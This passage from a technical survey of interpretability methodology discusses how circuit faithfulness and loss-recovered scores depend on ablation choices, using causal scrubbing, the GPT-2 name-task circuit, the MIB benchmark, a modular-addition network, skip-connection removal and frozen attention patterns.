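| Shuffled answers | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |

An earlier version of the hypothesis left out the check on the opening parenthesis and still recovered 88 percent of the loss. Causal scrubbing barely penalises a hypothesis that uses the wrong feature if that feature is strongly correlated with the right one.

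### Worse than a constant guess

The researchers later acknowledged that their most detailed hypothesis has a higher loss than a network that ignores its input. In the test data, 26 percent of the strings are balanced, so a constant guess of 26 percent has a loss of −(0.26 ln 0.26 + 0.74 ln 0.74) = 0.573, less than half the hypothesis's loss of 1.22. The reported 72 percent is correct, since (4.30 − 1.22) / 4.30 = 0.72, but the constant guess recovers 87 percent by the same formula. With the constant guess as the baseline, the hypothesis would score about −113 percent.

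They replied that the result is still meaningful because the original network is extremely confident. Scrubbing preserves this confidence, so each mistake adds a lot to the loss, whereas a constant guess adds much less when it is wrong. They expected that rescaling and shifting the scrubbed network's outputs to fit the data would bring its loss well below that of a constant guess. The accuracy figures partly support them, since the scrubbed network is right 82 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for always answering "unbalanced". A critic answered that nobody else should be expected to care about worse-than-constant numbers without extensive further justification. Reporting the recalibrated loss would have been a simple way to provide some of that justification.

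A few months after publication, one of Redwood Research's authors wrote that their biggest regret was thinking they knew how to interpret these percentages. This author would have been inclined to call an explanation basically correct if it scored 95 percent, but the actual scores were too low for that and too high to dismiss. The results were also part of why the group gave up interpretability research. However, a researcher who applied the method to published explanations of small networks trained on modular arithmetic reported that those explanations held up quite well.

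### One circuit under many tests

Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two used the same ablation method. They then retested a circuit that other researchers had found by hand in GPT-2 small, for prompts like the one about Mary and John. The original study had ablated every node outside the circuit by replacing its activation with a mean value, computed separately for each token position, and reported that 87 percent of the logit difference remained.

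| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | Substantially higher |
| Resample instead of using means | Lower |
| Ablate at all token positions | Lower |
| Use more prompts to compute the means | Higher |
| Use only prompts whose answer is the second name | Higher than if the answer is the first name |
| Average the percentages of single prompts | Substantially higher |

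Scores ranged from below zero to above 100 percent, depending on the combination. The effect of resampling was statistically significant for nodes but not for edges. The researchers who found the circuit had described it as a set of edges at specific token positions, so ablating edges at those positions is the closest test of their hypothesis. In that test, the median score was well over 100 percent.

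The choice of ablation also affects which circuit counts as correct. Miller and colleagues examined a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, so its true algorithm was known. One of its edges carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Resampling replaces this information with an identical copy, so the edge looks unnecessary, whereas zero ablation destroys it and makes the edge look essential. An earlier study searched for the circuit with resampling but judged the results against the circuit implied by zero ablation, and so concluded that three search methods fell short. When Miller and colleagues used resampling for both steps and had all three methods rank edges, each recovered the circuit perfectly.

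### Scores above 100 percent, and averages

A score above 100 percent is also a mismatch between the circuit and the full model. If the logit for "John" exceeds the logit for "Mary" by 3.0 in the full model and by 4.5 in the circuit, the score is 150 percent. Something outside the circuit must reduce the difference in the full model, and the hypothesis omits it. Redwood Research describes how this can mislead. The GPT-2 small circuit for these prompts includes heads that reduce the logit difference in favor of the correct name. These heads presumably help on other text, but on these prompts they only make predictions worse. An explanation that ignores them will overestimate how much the remaining heads contribute, and may seem complete when it is not.

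Averages can hide such mismatches. If a circuit scores 140 percent on half the prompts and 60 percent on the other half, its average is 100 percent, even though it is 40 points off on every prompt. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports an average faithfulness of 1.01 for circuits of 20 neurons, and notes that values above 1 occur when the omitted neurons have a net suppressive effect. It also reports that 14 of the 16 circuits reached at least 0.95.

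The order of averaging also matters. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4.0 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3.0 and 1.0.

- Average first, then divide: 2.0 / 2.05 = 98 percent.
- Divide first, then average: (75 percent + 1,000 percent) / 2 = 538 percent.

Neither figure describes either prompt. The second prompt's score is enormous because the full model hardly distinguishes between the two names, so the denominator is close to zero. Miller and colleagues found prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent. Even among the middle half of their prompts, scores varied by up to 50 percentage points.

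A study should therefore show the distribution over individual examples, or at least the median, the quartiles and the worst cases. This also applies to plain losses, since one version of GPT-2 XL without normalisation had a normal median loss but an enormous mean. Miller and colleagues recommend evaluating the worst case as well as the average. The worst case may matter more for safety uses, because a circuit that fails on one prompt in a hundred could be missing the mechanism an auditor is looking for.

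### Fitting the replacement value

If the ablation method partly determines the score, researchers can choose the replacement value by a rule instead of by habit. Li and Janson's rule, which they call optimal ablation, is to use the constant that gives the lowest expected loss. They prove that no other replacement that is independent of the input can do better. Any such replacement is either a constant or a random draw from several values. The expected loss of a random draw is an average of the losses from the individual values, so it cannot be lower than the loss from the best of them.

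Li and Janson applied optimal ablation to GPT-2 small and found that small circuits accounted for much more of the behaviour than earlier tests had suggested. For prompts like the one about Mary and John, the best circuits with 1,000 edges had 32 percent lower loss under optimal ablation than with counterfactual values, 62 percent lower than with means and 88 percent lower than with resampling. The hand-found circuit also compared better under optimal ablation, where the best circuit of the same size had only 29 percent less loss. Under the other methods, even smaller circuits had 84 to 85 percent less loss than the hand-found one.

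These constants are optimised on the task's own prompts, so they can supply anything that all the prompts have in common, such as the fact that a name comes next. The low losses therefore show how well a circuit distinguishes between prompts of this kind, but not that it could produce the behaviour without the rest of the network.

### A common benchmark

Mueller and colleagues built their benchmark, MIB, so that researchers could compare methods of finding circuits under the same conditions. It covers four tasks and models from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B, which has eight billion parameters. Its faithfulness score is

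f = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full) − m(empty))

where m is a logit difference and "empty" is the model with every component ablated. The formula has the same form as loss recovered, with the empty circuit as its baseline. Each method has to supply circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1 to 100 percent of the edges.

The benchmark then summarises the curve of f against size in two ways. The circuit performance ratio is the area under the curve, so a higher f always raises it. The circuit-model distance is the area between the curve and the line f = 1, so it rises above its ideal value of zero whether the circuit does worse or better than the full model. An analyst looking for components that promote a behaviour can use the ratio, but the distance is the appropriate measure for explaining the model's whole algorithm, including the parts that work against the right answer.

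In the Mary-and-John task, random circuits had a distance of 0.75 in GPT-2 small and 0.74 in Llama-3.1 8B. Edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of cutting each edge, reached 0.03 and 0.01 with counterfactual values. On the harder of two sets of school science questions, its distance in the Llama model was higher, at 0.18. The replacement value mattered here too, as the same method had a distance of 0.29 or 0.30 in GPT-2 small when it searched with means or optimal constants. Mueller and colleagues had expected this because they scored every circuit with counterfactual values, which favours circuits found the same way.

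These averages barely reflect how a method performs on small circuits. The area is measured along the share of edges, so circuits with less than one percent of the edges occupy less than one percent of the horizontal axis. A method could fail completely at those sizes and lose only about 0.01 in area. Small circuits are the ones a person could hope to read, so *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) proposes a summary that gives them more weight.

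The benchmark also includes a model that its designers trained to implement a known circuit. They measured how often each method ranked a true edge above a false one. Chance would give 0.5, and the best method scored 0.81. Measuring the exact effect of cutting each edge scored only 0.28, although it had given the best distance in GPT-2 small, 0.02. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples, because the exact method is slow. They add that the effects of cutting edges one at a time may not predict the effect of cutting many together. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that methods that combined several rankings or filtered out components with unstable effects did particularly well in a later competition on the benchmark.

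### How much circuits vary

Most studies report a single circuit but not how much it would change with different prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as a statistical estimate and measure its variance. For each prompt, they computed the exact effect of ablating each edge in GPT-2 small. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often close to half the mean effect. When they estimated effects with edge attribution patching, it often exceeded the mean.

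Méloux and colleagues then repeated the whole search on 100 datasets, each drawn at random with replacement from the original prompts. To compare two circuits, they divided the number of edges in both by the number in at least one. This overlap averaged 0.561 across three tasks and three models of up to about one billion parameters. Two circuits of equal size with that overlap share about 72 percent of their edges. They tentatively suggest a minimum overlap of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable, which corresponds to about 89 percent. Paraphrasing the prompts changed the circuits less, with an overlap of 0.799.

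Changing the settings of the search could have a much larger effect. Two versions of the same method were run on an instruction-tuned Llama model with one billion parameters to find the circuit that completes a range of years with a later year. They returned circuits of 10 and 28 edges that shared three edges, an overlap of 0.086. One circuit disagreed with the full model on 20 percent of inputs and the other on 19 percent, so an analyst could not have used a faithfulness score to decide which to believe.

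Some of the other instability is less surprising because the circuits matched the full model poorly. In the resampling experiment, they disagreed with it on 44 percent of inputs on average. Differences in which edges a circuit includes may also matter less than they seem to. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for copying a repeated sequence and found that circuits with different edges performed the same function. In every model above 70 million parameters, the edges that most of the circuits shared recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. An analyst can therefore repeat the search several times and keep only the edges that most runs select.

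### Removing the circuit itself

The tests so far show whether a circuit is sufficient. To test whether it is also necessary, an analyst ablates the circuit and keeps the rest of the network. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) requires both tests, with a perfect circuit scoring 1 when everything else is ablated and 0 when only the circuit is. In *Sparse Transformer*, 20 neurons were usually enough to reproduce a prediction. But for 5 of the 16 circuits, removing those neurons left more than a fifth of the target word's probability intact, so other pathways could support the same word. Later components can also compensate for a removal, an effect called self-repair, so the network may have been using a circuit even if ablating it has little effect.

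A circuit can also be larger than necessary. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* turns such requirements into statistical tests and applies them to published circuits. One circuit, which completes Python documentation, passed the minimality test. Two others could lose 20 percent of their edges with little effect on how well they approximated the model.

A different problem is that the score is no longer independent evidence when a search makes circuits as small as possible while keeping that score high. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes a pruning method that uses mean ablation to extract small, readable circuits from models trained with mostly zero weights. In a replication, *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026), zero ablation usually gave much smaller circuits at the same loss. The replication also found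 evidence that the pruned circuits, though they perform the task well, do not reflect how the models compute their answers.

An analyst can check every possibility in a very small circuit. A circuit with 13 edges, for example, has only 8,192 subsets and 78 pairs of edges. Senthil Kumar checked 19 circuits this way and found that 11 were exactly minimal, while the rest contained edges that could be removed. To get circuits this small, Senthil Kumar first trained an adapter, a small set of additional weights, to concentrate each behaviour in fewer edges. The minimality result therefore applies to the adapted networks. The corresponding circuits in the original models were too large to test exhaustively.

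## Dropping skip connections and other paths

Leaving one path out of an otherwise complete network is a more modest simplification than isolating a circuit, which keeps only a few connections. Researchers usually do it because the remaining equation is much easier to read. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) did this with a tiny transformer whose algorithm they worked out in unusual detail. They published the loss after each removal, so readers can check whether it was justified.

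### A network that adds modulo 113

Adding modulo 113 means subtracting 113 whenever the sum reaches 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The network receives three tokens, a, b and "=", and produces its answer at "=". It has about 227,000 parameters and one layer, with four attention heads, 512 MLP neurons, a residual stream of 128 entries and no normalisation. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It memorised those pairs early but learned to add the others only after about 10,000 passes through the data, a delay that researchers call grokking.

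The network treats numbers as angles. For a frequency k, let w = 2πk/113.

1. The embedding turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b into cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention and MLP layers combine these into the cosine and sine of the sum, using identities such as cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb).
3. For every candidate answer c, the output matrices compute cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b)) sin(wc). This equals 1, its maximum, when c is the right answer.

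With a single frequency, the network could barely separate the right answer from some wrong ones. For example, a candidate that is off by 8 scores 0.998 at k = 14 but −0.990 at k = 35. The network adds up five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and only the right answer scores high on all of them.

The simplification concerns the last step. If x′ is the residual stream after attention and n is the vector of neuron activations, then, leaving out a constant bias,

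logits = W_U x′ + W_U W_out n

The first term is the skip connection around the MLP. Without it, the neurons determine the logits entirely, through the product W_U W_out. Nanda and colleagues found that this product consists almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, so dropping the skip connection makes the whole output step readable. Subtracting these directions leaves less than 0.55 percent of the matrix's overall size.

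### What each removal costs

| Change to the network | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove attention from "=" to itself | No effect on performance |
| Replace the skip around the MLP with its average | 7.25 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the skip around the MLP with zeros | 9.12 × 10⁻⁷ |
| *For comparison: guessing evenly among 113 answers* | 4.73 |
| Replace the skip around attention with zeros | 19.1 |
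| Replace the attention heads' outputs with zeros | 24.3 |

Each head puts only 0.1 to 0.4 percent of its attention on "=" itself, so that path can be dropped. Removing the skip connection around the MLP leaves accuracy unchanged, so Nanda and colleagues concluded that they could ignore it. The heads and the skip connection around them, however, are crucial.

The figure of 19.1 is easy to misread because the skip connection around attention carries no information about a or b. The loss depends only on the model's output at "=", where the stream before attention is the embedding of "=" plus a position vector. As Nanda and colleagues point out, this sum is the same for every pair of numbers. Mean ablation of the skip connection would therefore change nothing. An analyst could also remove the connection exactly, by adding the constant to the MLP's input bias and its effect on the logits to an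 output bias.

The skip connection around the MLP, by contrast, carries what the heads have written about a and b, yet the network performs almost as well without it. Zero ablation therefore gives a higher loss for the path that carries no information than for this one.

### Relative and absolute loss

Removing the skip connection around the MLP multiplies the loss by 3.0 under mean ablation and by 3.8 under zero ablation. Nanda and colleagues call this increase significant but say it can be ignored because the baseline loss is so small. Whether ignoring it is justified depends on what the analyst wants to explain.

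When the probability of the right answer is close to 1, the loss is almost equal to the total probability of the wrong answers. The intact network therefore gives wrong answers a total probability of about 2.4 in ten million on average, and the network without the skip gives them about 9.1 in ten million. If even guessing counts as 0 percent and the intact network as 100 percent, the network without the skip recovers 99.99999 percent of the loss. The skip is therefore negligible for explaining how the network gets the right answer.

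The trained network does use the skip connection. Four more training runs with the same set-up ended with losses between 2.05 and 2.33 × 10⁻⁷, so a threefold rise after ablation is far larger than the variation between runs. If the loss were the same on every pair, the log-odds of the right answer would be 15.2 in the intact network, 14.1 after mean ablation and 13.9 after zero ablation. The skip connection would then account for 7 to 9 percent of the network's confidence, measured in logits. An explanation of the network's exact confidence, or of what training was still improving once every answer was right, would have to include it.

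Each network also needs its own small-baseline argument. Nanda and colleagues repeated the mean ablation in networks with other set-ups, each time on the skip connection around the last MLP.

| Networks | Loss before | Loss after | Ratio | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other shares of training data | 1.83 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.74 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.2 | 100% → 100% |
| Modulo 109 | 1.94 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.53 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.4 | 100% → 100% |
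| Modulo 53 | 5.96 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.5 | 100% → 100% |
| Two layers | 0.0197 | 0.0463 | 2.4 | 99.6% → 98.7% |
| Trained with 20% dropout | 0.215 | 0.205 | 0.95 | 99.7% → 99.7% |
| Trained with 50% dropout | 0.0047 | 0.0036 | 0.77 | 100% → 100% |

The two-layer networks are the only ones that lose accuracy, even though they have one of the smaller ratios. Their error rate roughly triples, from 0.4 to 1.3 percent. Nanda and colleagues still describe the skip as unimportant because accuracy stays high. That claim is harder to accept than in the one-layer case, although the losses vary so much between runs that one or two networks may account for most of the rise.

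Neither the absolute rise nor the ratio can be applied unchanged to language models. A rise of 6.7 × 10⁻⁷ nats would be undetectable in GPT-2 small, whose design reaches a loss of about 3 nats. A fourfold rise would take that loss to 12 nats, worse than guessing evenly among 50,000 tokens. The ratio also means something different for text. Addition has one right answer, so a perfect network would have zero loss, and any loss is the network's error. Much of a language model's loss comes from text that nobody could predict, and including that part in the denominator makes any damage look smaller.

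### Simplifications that lower the loss

Several of Nanda and colleagues' simplifications improved the network.

| Simplification | Loss | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons with formulas in sines and cosines | 2.48 × 10⁻⁷ | +3% |
| Replace the softmax in attention with a linear fit | 2.12 × 10⁻⁷ | −12% |
| Keep only ten directions of the neuron activations | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ | −50% |
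| Keep only the five frequencies in the logits | 7.24 × 10⁻⁸ | −70% |
| Keep only the predicted cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) terms in the neurons | 5.54 × 10⁻⁸ | −77% |
| Replace the logits with a weighted sum of five cosines | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ | −80% |

These results are strong evidence that the algorithm is sufficient. In the last row, the researchers fitted the weights to the network's own logits, so the improvement didn't come from tuning the weights to the right answers. As further evidence, when they removed the ten directions and kept the rest of the neuron activations, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than guessing. In the four other runs, keeping only the key frequencies also lowered the loss, while removing them raised it to between 6.5 and 11.

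However, the paper measures gains and losses differently. It presents the drop to 5.54 × 10⁻⁸ as a 77 percent improvement, but sets aside the 200 to 280 percent rise from dropping the skip connection because the baseline is small. By the log-odds calculation above, the improvement is about 1.5 logits and the damage is 1.1 to 1.3 logits, so if one is too small to matter, the other is too.

A lower loss also shows that the discarded part, on average, shifted probability towards wrong answers, so an explanation without it describes a better adder than the network that training produced. The weighted sum of cosines leaves 5 percent of the variance in the logits unexplained. Some of that could be left over from memorising the training pairs, since Nanda and colleagues found that the network forms its general algorithm well before training removes the memorised solution. Some could come from neurons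 that only approximate multiplication. To tell these apart, an analyst could compare the effect of the discarded part on training pairs and on unseen pairs. If the aim is to copy the network rather than to solve the task, the analyst should compare the explanation's logits directly with the network's.

### The direct path in a language model

The skip around the last MLP carries a constant and the output of four heads in the one-layer network, but in an 80-layer language model it carries the embedding and the outputs of 80 attention layers and 79 MLP layers. Removing the skip from the larger model would delete nearly everything the model had computed. The analyst can therefore use only a narrower version of the simplification there, dropping one term of the sum that the skip carries, either entirely or only from the input to one component.

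The simplest such term is the direct path from the embedding to the logits, W_U W_E. It cannot move information between positions, so it can only predict the next token from the current one. Elhage and colleagues showed that in a transformer without layers, this product can at best reproduce bigram statistics, which record how often each token follows another. In deeper models, they expected it to supply the bigram statistics that the other paths don't, such as "Obama" following "Barack".

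Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, tested how well the direct path alone reproduces bigram predictions. They set all weights outside the path to zero, except those of the normalisation, and correlated the model's loss on each token with that of a real bigram table. They compared the direct path with subnetworks they had trained to reproduce the table by choosing which of the model's weights to keep.

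| Model | Direct path alone | With a learned linear map added | Trained subnetwork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 160 million parameters | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| GPT-2 small, retrained | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.99 |

The direct path is therefore a poor bigram table in all three models. The first MLP layer contains the largest share of the weights in the trained subnetworks. This agrees with Chang and Bergen's measurements of the residual stream in GPT-2 large (774 million parameters), where the first layer sharply rotates the stream away from the current token's embedding and towards the final prediction. An analyst who drops the first MLP and reads bigrams from W_U W_E would miss most of the mechanism.

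Chang and Bergen kept the direct path and removed the rest, so these results don't show that a model can do without it. To test whether a model needs the direct path, an analyst would subtract the embedding from the stream just before the unembedding. Every layer would still receive the embedding, but it would no longer contribute directly to the logits.

The same study gives a reason not to judge a path by its size. In the billion-parameter Pythia model, a subnetwork with 0.17 percent of the weights outside the embeddings still had a correlation of 0.96 with the bigram table. Removing this subnetwork badly damaged the full model, whose text collapsed into repetitions of one frequent token. Removing the same number of random weights, with the same distribution over layers, had almost no effect.

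### When an attention map leaves out the skip connection

Analysts sometimes drop a skip connection by accident, for example when they use an attention pattern to show where a layer's output comes from. The pattern leaves out the token's existing vector, to which the layer adds its result.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, measured how misleading this is. They split the output of each attention layer, including its skip connection and normalisation, into a part from the token itself and a part from all other tokens. The split is exact given the normalisation's scale for that input. They then divided the length of the part from other tokens by the sum of both lengths. Their main models were BERT-base and RoBERTa-base, which fill in missing words and have just over 100 million parameters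 each.

| What the analysis counts | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| The vectors that attention moves | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| Attention weights, plus a skip assumed to count equally | 48.6% | 47.9% |
| The vectors, plus the skip at its measured size | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| Normalisation as well | 18.8% | 16.2% |

Other tokens contribute less than a fifth of a layer's output when all of the layer's components are counted, but attention weights alone would put the share near 100 percent. The earlier correction, which gave attention and the skip connection equal weight, still overestimated the contribution of other tokens by more than a factor of two. That contribution was 37 percent in the smallest BERT model and 15 percent in BERT-large, so omitting the other components matters more in deeper models of this family.

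A vector's length does not determine its influence, though. In the modular-addition network, the skip connection around attention carries a constant vector, and large language models have something similar. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) examined massive activations in the Llama and Qwen model families, which are entries of the residual stream that often exceed typical values by several orders of magnitude. After normalisation, the affected tokens become almost constant inputs to the next layer. This lets them serve as attention sinks, tokens that heads attend to regardless of content.

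Massive activations depend on skip connections. According to *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026), certain MLP layers create these activations, and only the residual stream then carries them through the middle of the network. Zeroing the skip connections there would destroy the attention sinks along with the information in the stream, and an analyst could not tell from the loss which of the two had mattered.

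### Skipping whole layers

The opposite simplification keeps the skip connection and drops the layer. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) dropped one layer at a time from Llama 3.1 70B and measured how much each later layer's output changed on ten school mathematics problems. They took the largest change over all tokens and problems so as not to miss layers that matter only occasionally.

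When Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer in the second half of the model, it had little effect on what later layers computed, but it changed the final prediction about as much as skipping an earlier layer did. The layers in the second half work largely independently of one another, each adjusting the output directly. Skipping one of them only at earlier tokens had hardly any effect on later tokens, except for a few layers at the very top.

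The same path can thus be negligible for one question and essential for another. An analyst could reasonably leave out most of the upper half of this model when studying how information from the problem reaches later tokens, but not when explaining the probability of the next token. The researchers tested only ten problems, and they chose mathematics because it is especially sensitive to such changes, so in either case the analyst would need to run a test on their own inputs.

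A direct path between two layers can matter even when they are far apart, so distance is no reason to drop it. Csordás and colleagues separated direct effects from those that pass through other layers by subtracting one layer's contribution from a later layer's input without letting the change spread. Some of the strong direct links they found were between distant layers. Elhage and colleagues had described such links as "virtual weights", the product of one layer's output matrix and a later layer's input matrix.

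How much an analyst can remove depends on the task. Csordás and colleagues cite a study that removed half of a model's layers with little effect on a broad multiple-choice exam, but not on mathematics. Laitenberger, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *What Layers When*, trained small gates that decide which tokens can skip a layer. Instruction-tuned models matched their original quality with close to 50 percent less computation. On long-form reasoning, the gates saved at most 15 percent of the computation while keeping more than 90 percent of the original accuracy. *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (2025) reports that removing layers also harms test-time scaling, in which a model gets better answers by doing more computation per question. Good performance on a short-answer benchmark without a layer is therefore weak evidence that the layer does nothing.

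### Training without the path

Many studies that remove parts of a network adjust the rest afterwards. *Hopscotch* (2025) skips attention layers, which changes the inputs to the layers that follow. To compensate, it learns four scaling factors per block, two for the outputs of attention and the MLP and two for the skip connections. This adjustment makes sense when the goal is a model that needs less compute, but it tests whether the network could work without the layer. An analyst needs to know whether the original network uses the layer. These questions can have different answers. *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove* (2026) reports that the best layers to remove from a language model depend on whether the model will be repaired afterwards.

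Training a network without a skip connection from the start is even further from the original question. Babariya (2026), in *A Reproducibility Study of Partial Residual Ablations in Pre-LN Transformers*, did this with models the size of GPT-2 small, using five random starts for each of the first three versions below and one for the last.

| Skip connections in every layer | Loss |
|---|---|
| Both | 4.58 |
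| Only around attention | 6.04 |
| Only around the MLP | 7.57 |
| Neither | 7.58 |

As in the modular-addition network, removing the skip around attention did more damage than removing the one around the MLP. *Key and Value Weights Are Probably All You Need* (2025) cites similar findings for vision transformers. The resemblance to the addition network only weakly supports the simplification, since dropping the skip around the MLP still raised the loss by about 1.5 nats here. The damage in the addition network also came from deleting a constant, whereas Babariya's models had to learn without the path. The ranking also depends on the code, since both versions with one skip did equally badly in Babariya's first implementation, with a loss of about 7.43. Even the complete model was far from fully trained, since Oskin's model of the same design reached a loss of 2.94 on its own test text.

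Theorists sometimes justify omitting skip connections by pointing to what transformers can do without them. *Improving Model Representation and Reducing KV Cache via Skip Connections* (2025) proves a result for a two-layer model without skip connections. It justifies leaving them out partly by arguing that this doesn't appear to reduce a transformer's ability to learn from examples in its prompt. That may justify studying the simpler model, but it isn't evidence that a trained model with skip connections works the same way.

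A skip connection can't always be folded into the MLP the way two consecutive linear maps can be merged into one. *Can an MLP Absorb Its Skip Connection Exactly?* (Mijoski and Karbevski, 2026) proves that if the gated MLPs used in most newer models have no biases, none of them, of any width, can equal another one plus a skip. Each gated neuron multiplies two quantities that both shrink with the input, so when a small input shrinks to a tenth of its size, the MLP's output shrinks to about a hundredth, while the skip's output shrinks only to a tenth.

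For MLPs without gates, such as those with GPT-2's type of activation function, absorption at the same width is possible only for a vanishingly small set of weights. Adding as many neurons as the stream has entries generally makes it possible. The proofs again assume that the MLP has no biases, but GPT-2's MLPs do. They also concern only exact equality on every input, so a close approximation on real text remains possible, but the analyst has to justify it by measurement rather than algebra.

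### Checks before dropping a path in a large model

The evidence from the addition network doesn't justify the same omission in a language model. An analyst who wants to drop a path there can make the following checks.

1. **Specify both ends of the path and the token positions.** "Ignoring the embedding" could mean hiding it from the logits or from every layer. The analyst should also confirm that the model adds its skip connections in the ordinary way. Mijoski and Karbevski note that some newer designs, called hyper-connections, replace the plain skip with learned mixing matrices.
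2. **Keep the constant part.** Replace the path with its average, or with the constant that gives the lowest loss, and treat that constant as a bias. If zeros do much more damage than the average, the network relied on an offset.
3. **Compare the damage with something.** Report the rise in nats and the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original, with the spread over individual tokens. Chang and Bergen's random subnetworks show how to choose a comparison of the same size. Where several training runs exist, the variation between them gives another.
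4. **Look where the path should matter most.** For the direct path, this means fixed pairs such as "Barack Obama". For upper layers, it means the next token's exact probabilities, and for any whole layer it should include long reasoning.
5. **Drop everything at once.** If leaving out one path in each of 80 layers cost 0.01 nats per layer and the costs simply added up, the total would be 0.8 nats, enough to more than double the perplexity. The costs may also interact, so only a joint test can show the real total.
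6. **Leave the remaining weights alone.** Any retraining or rescaling should come after the measurement, with its results reported separately. Even then, self-repair can hide the effect of dropping the path, which calls for a test of its own.

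## Freezing attention patterns

Freezing an attention pattern keeps every path in the network and exactly reproduces the original output on the input that supplied the pattern. But the resulting explanation leaves out why the heads attend where they do, which can be anything from a side issue to most of the computation.

### What freezing makes linear

A head's output at position i is

output(i) = Σ_j A(i, j) W_O W_V x_j

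Normally the attention weights A(i, j) also depend on the residual stream, through the queries, the keys and the softmax. Once the analyst replaces them with recorded numbers, the formula multiplies each x_j only by constants, so the output is linear in x. Because x_j is the normalised stream, the analyst must also freeze the normalisation scale to make the output linear in the stream itself.

In the models that Elhage and colleagues studied, which have no MLP layers, freezing every attention pattern makes the logits a linear function of the tokens.

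Linearity lets the analyst split an effect into a sum over paths. Suppose a model has two layers with one head each. Let A₁ and A₂ be the frozen patterns, which mix positions, and let M₁ and M₂ be the two products W_O W_V, which act on each position's vector. The final stream is

x + A₁M₁x + A₂M₂x + A₂A₁M₂M₁x

The four terms correspond to the four routes through the model: past both heads, through either one alone, and through both in turn. The last term acts like an extra head with the pattern A₂A₁. For example, if both heads attend to the previous token, this extra head attends to the token two positions back.

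Elhage and colleagues used freezing to measure how much such two-head routes matter. They reran their two-layer model several times with the attention patterns fixed at their recorded values, each time letting information pass through one more head in succession. The runs therefore differed only in what the heads moved. They found a small effect, but stressed that it does not measure how one head influences where another attends. The induction heads in the same model depend on that influence, because a first-layer head supplies their keys, so an analyst who looked only at the frozen model would miss this step.

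### The cost in a two-token example

Suppose a head reads from two positions with scores of 2 and 0. The softmax turns these into weights of 0.88 and 0.12. If the values are 1 and −1, the output is 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76.

| Change | True output | Output with frozen pattern |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Raise the first value from 1 to 3 | 2.52 | 2.52 |
| Lower the first score from 2 to 0 | 0 | 0.76 |

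The frozen model handles the change of value perfectly and misses the change of score entirely. In a real network, the same vector x_j supplies both the key and the value, so most changes to it affect both. For small changes,

change in output = Σ_j A_j Δv_j + Σ_j A_j (v_j − output) Δs_j

where v_j is the value at position j and s_j its score. Freezing keeps the first sum and drops the second. In the example, the dropped part is 0.88 × (1 − 0.76) = 0.21 per unit of the first score.

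The second sum is zero if all positions carry the same value, because the output is then the same wherever the head attends. It is also small when the head puts nearly all its weight on one position. With scores of 7 and 0, a small change to the first score changes the output by only about 0.002 per unit, but lowering that score by 7 takes the output to 0. A test with small perturbations can therefore make freezing look safe when a larger change would redirect the head. An analyst can check by making the same change to the input twice, once with frozen patterns and once with free ones. The difference between the results is the part of the effect that depends on changes in attention.

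### Attention as a multiplier

In the network that adds modulo 113, the changing attention pattern does part of the arithmetic. The network's algorithm needs products such as cos(wa) sin(wb). A head with a frozen pattern can only add what it copies from a to what it copies from b, so it can't compute these products.

Each head reads at the "=" token, which pays almost no attention to itself, so a weight of A on the first number leaves 1 − A for the second. The query is the same for every pair of numbers, so each number's score comes from a fixed table C, and the softmax reduces to

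A = 1 / (1 + e^(C[b] − C[a]))

Nanda and colleagues found that each head's table is close to a wave with a single frequency, which explains between 92 and 99 percent of its variance. The difference C[a] − C[b] ranges from about −5 to 5, so the weight on a can be anything from below 1 percent to above 99 percent. Even over this range, a straight line explains 97.5 percent of the variance in A. Leaving out similar sine terms,

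A ≈ ½ + α (cos wa − cos wb)

Write f(a) for what the OV circuit copies from a. The head's output is then

A f(a) + (1 − A) f(b) = ½ (f(a) + f(b)) + (A − ½)(f(a) − f(b))

In two of the four heads, f consists almost entirely of sines and cosines of the same frequency as the pattern. The last term therefore contains products such as

(cos wa − cos wb)(sin wa − sin wb) = cos wa sin wa + cos wb sin wb − (cos wa sin wb + sin wa cos wb)

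The final bracket equals sin(w(a+b)), one of the quantities the algorithm needs. If the analyst freezes A at 0.7, the output becomes 0.7 f(a) + 0.3 f(b), and the product disappears. These heads would look like plain copying heads, and the analyst would have to attribute all the multiplication to the MLP layer.

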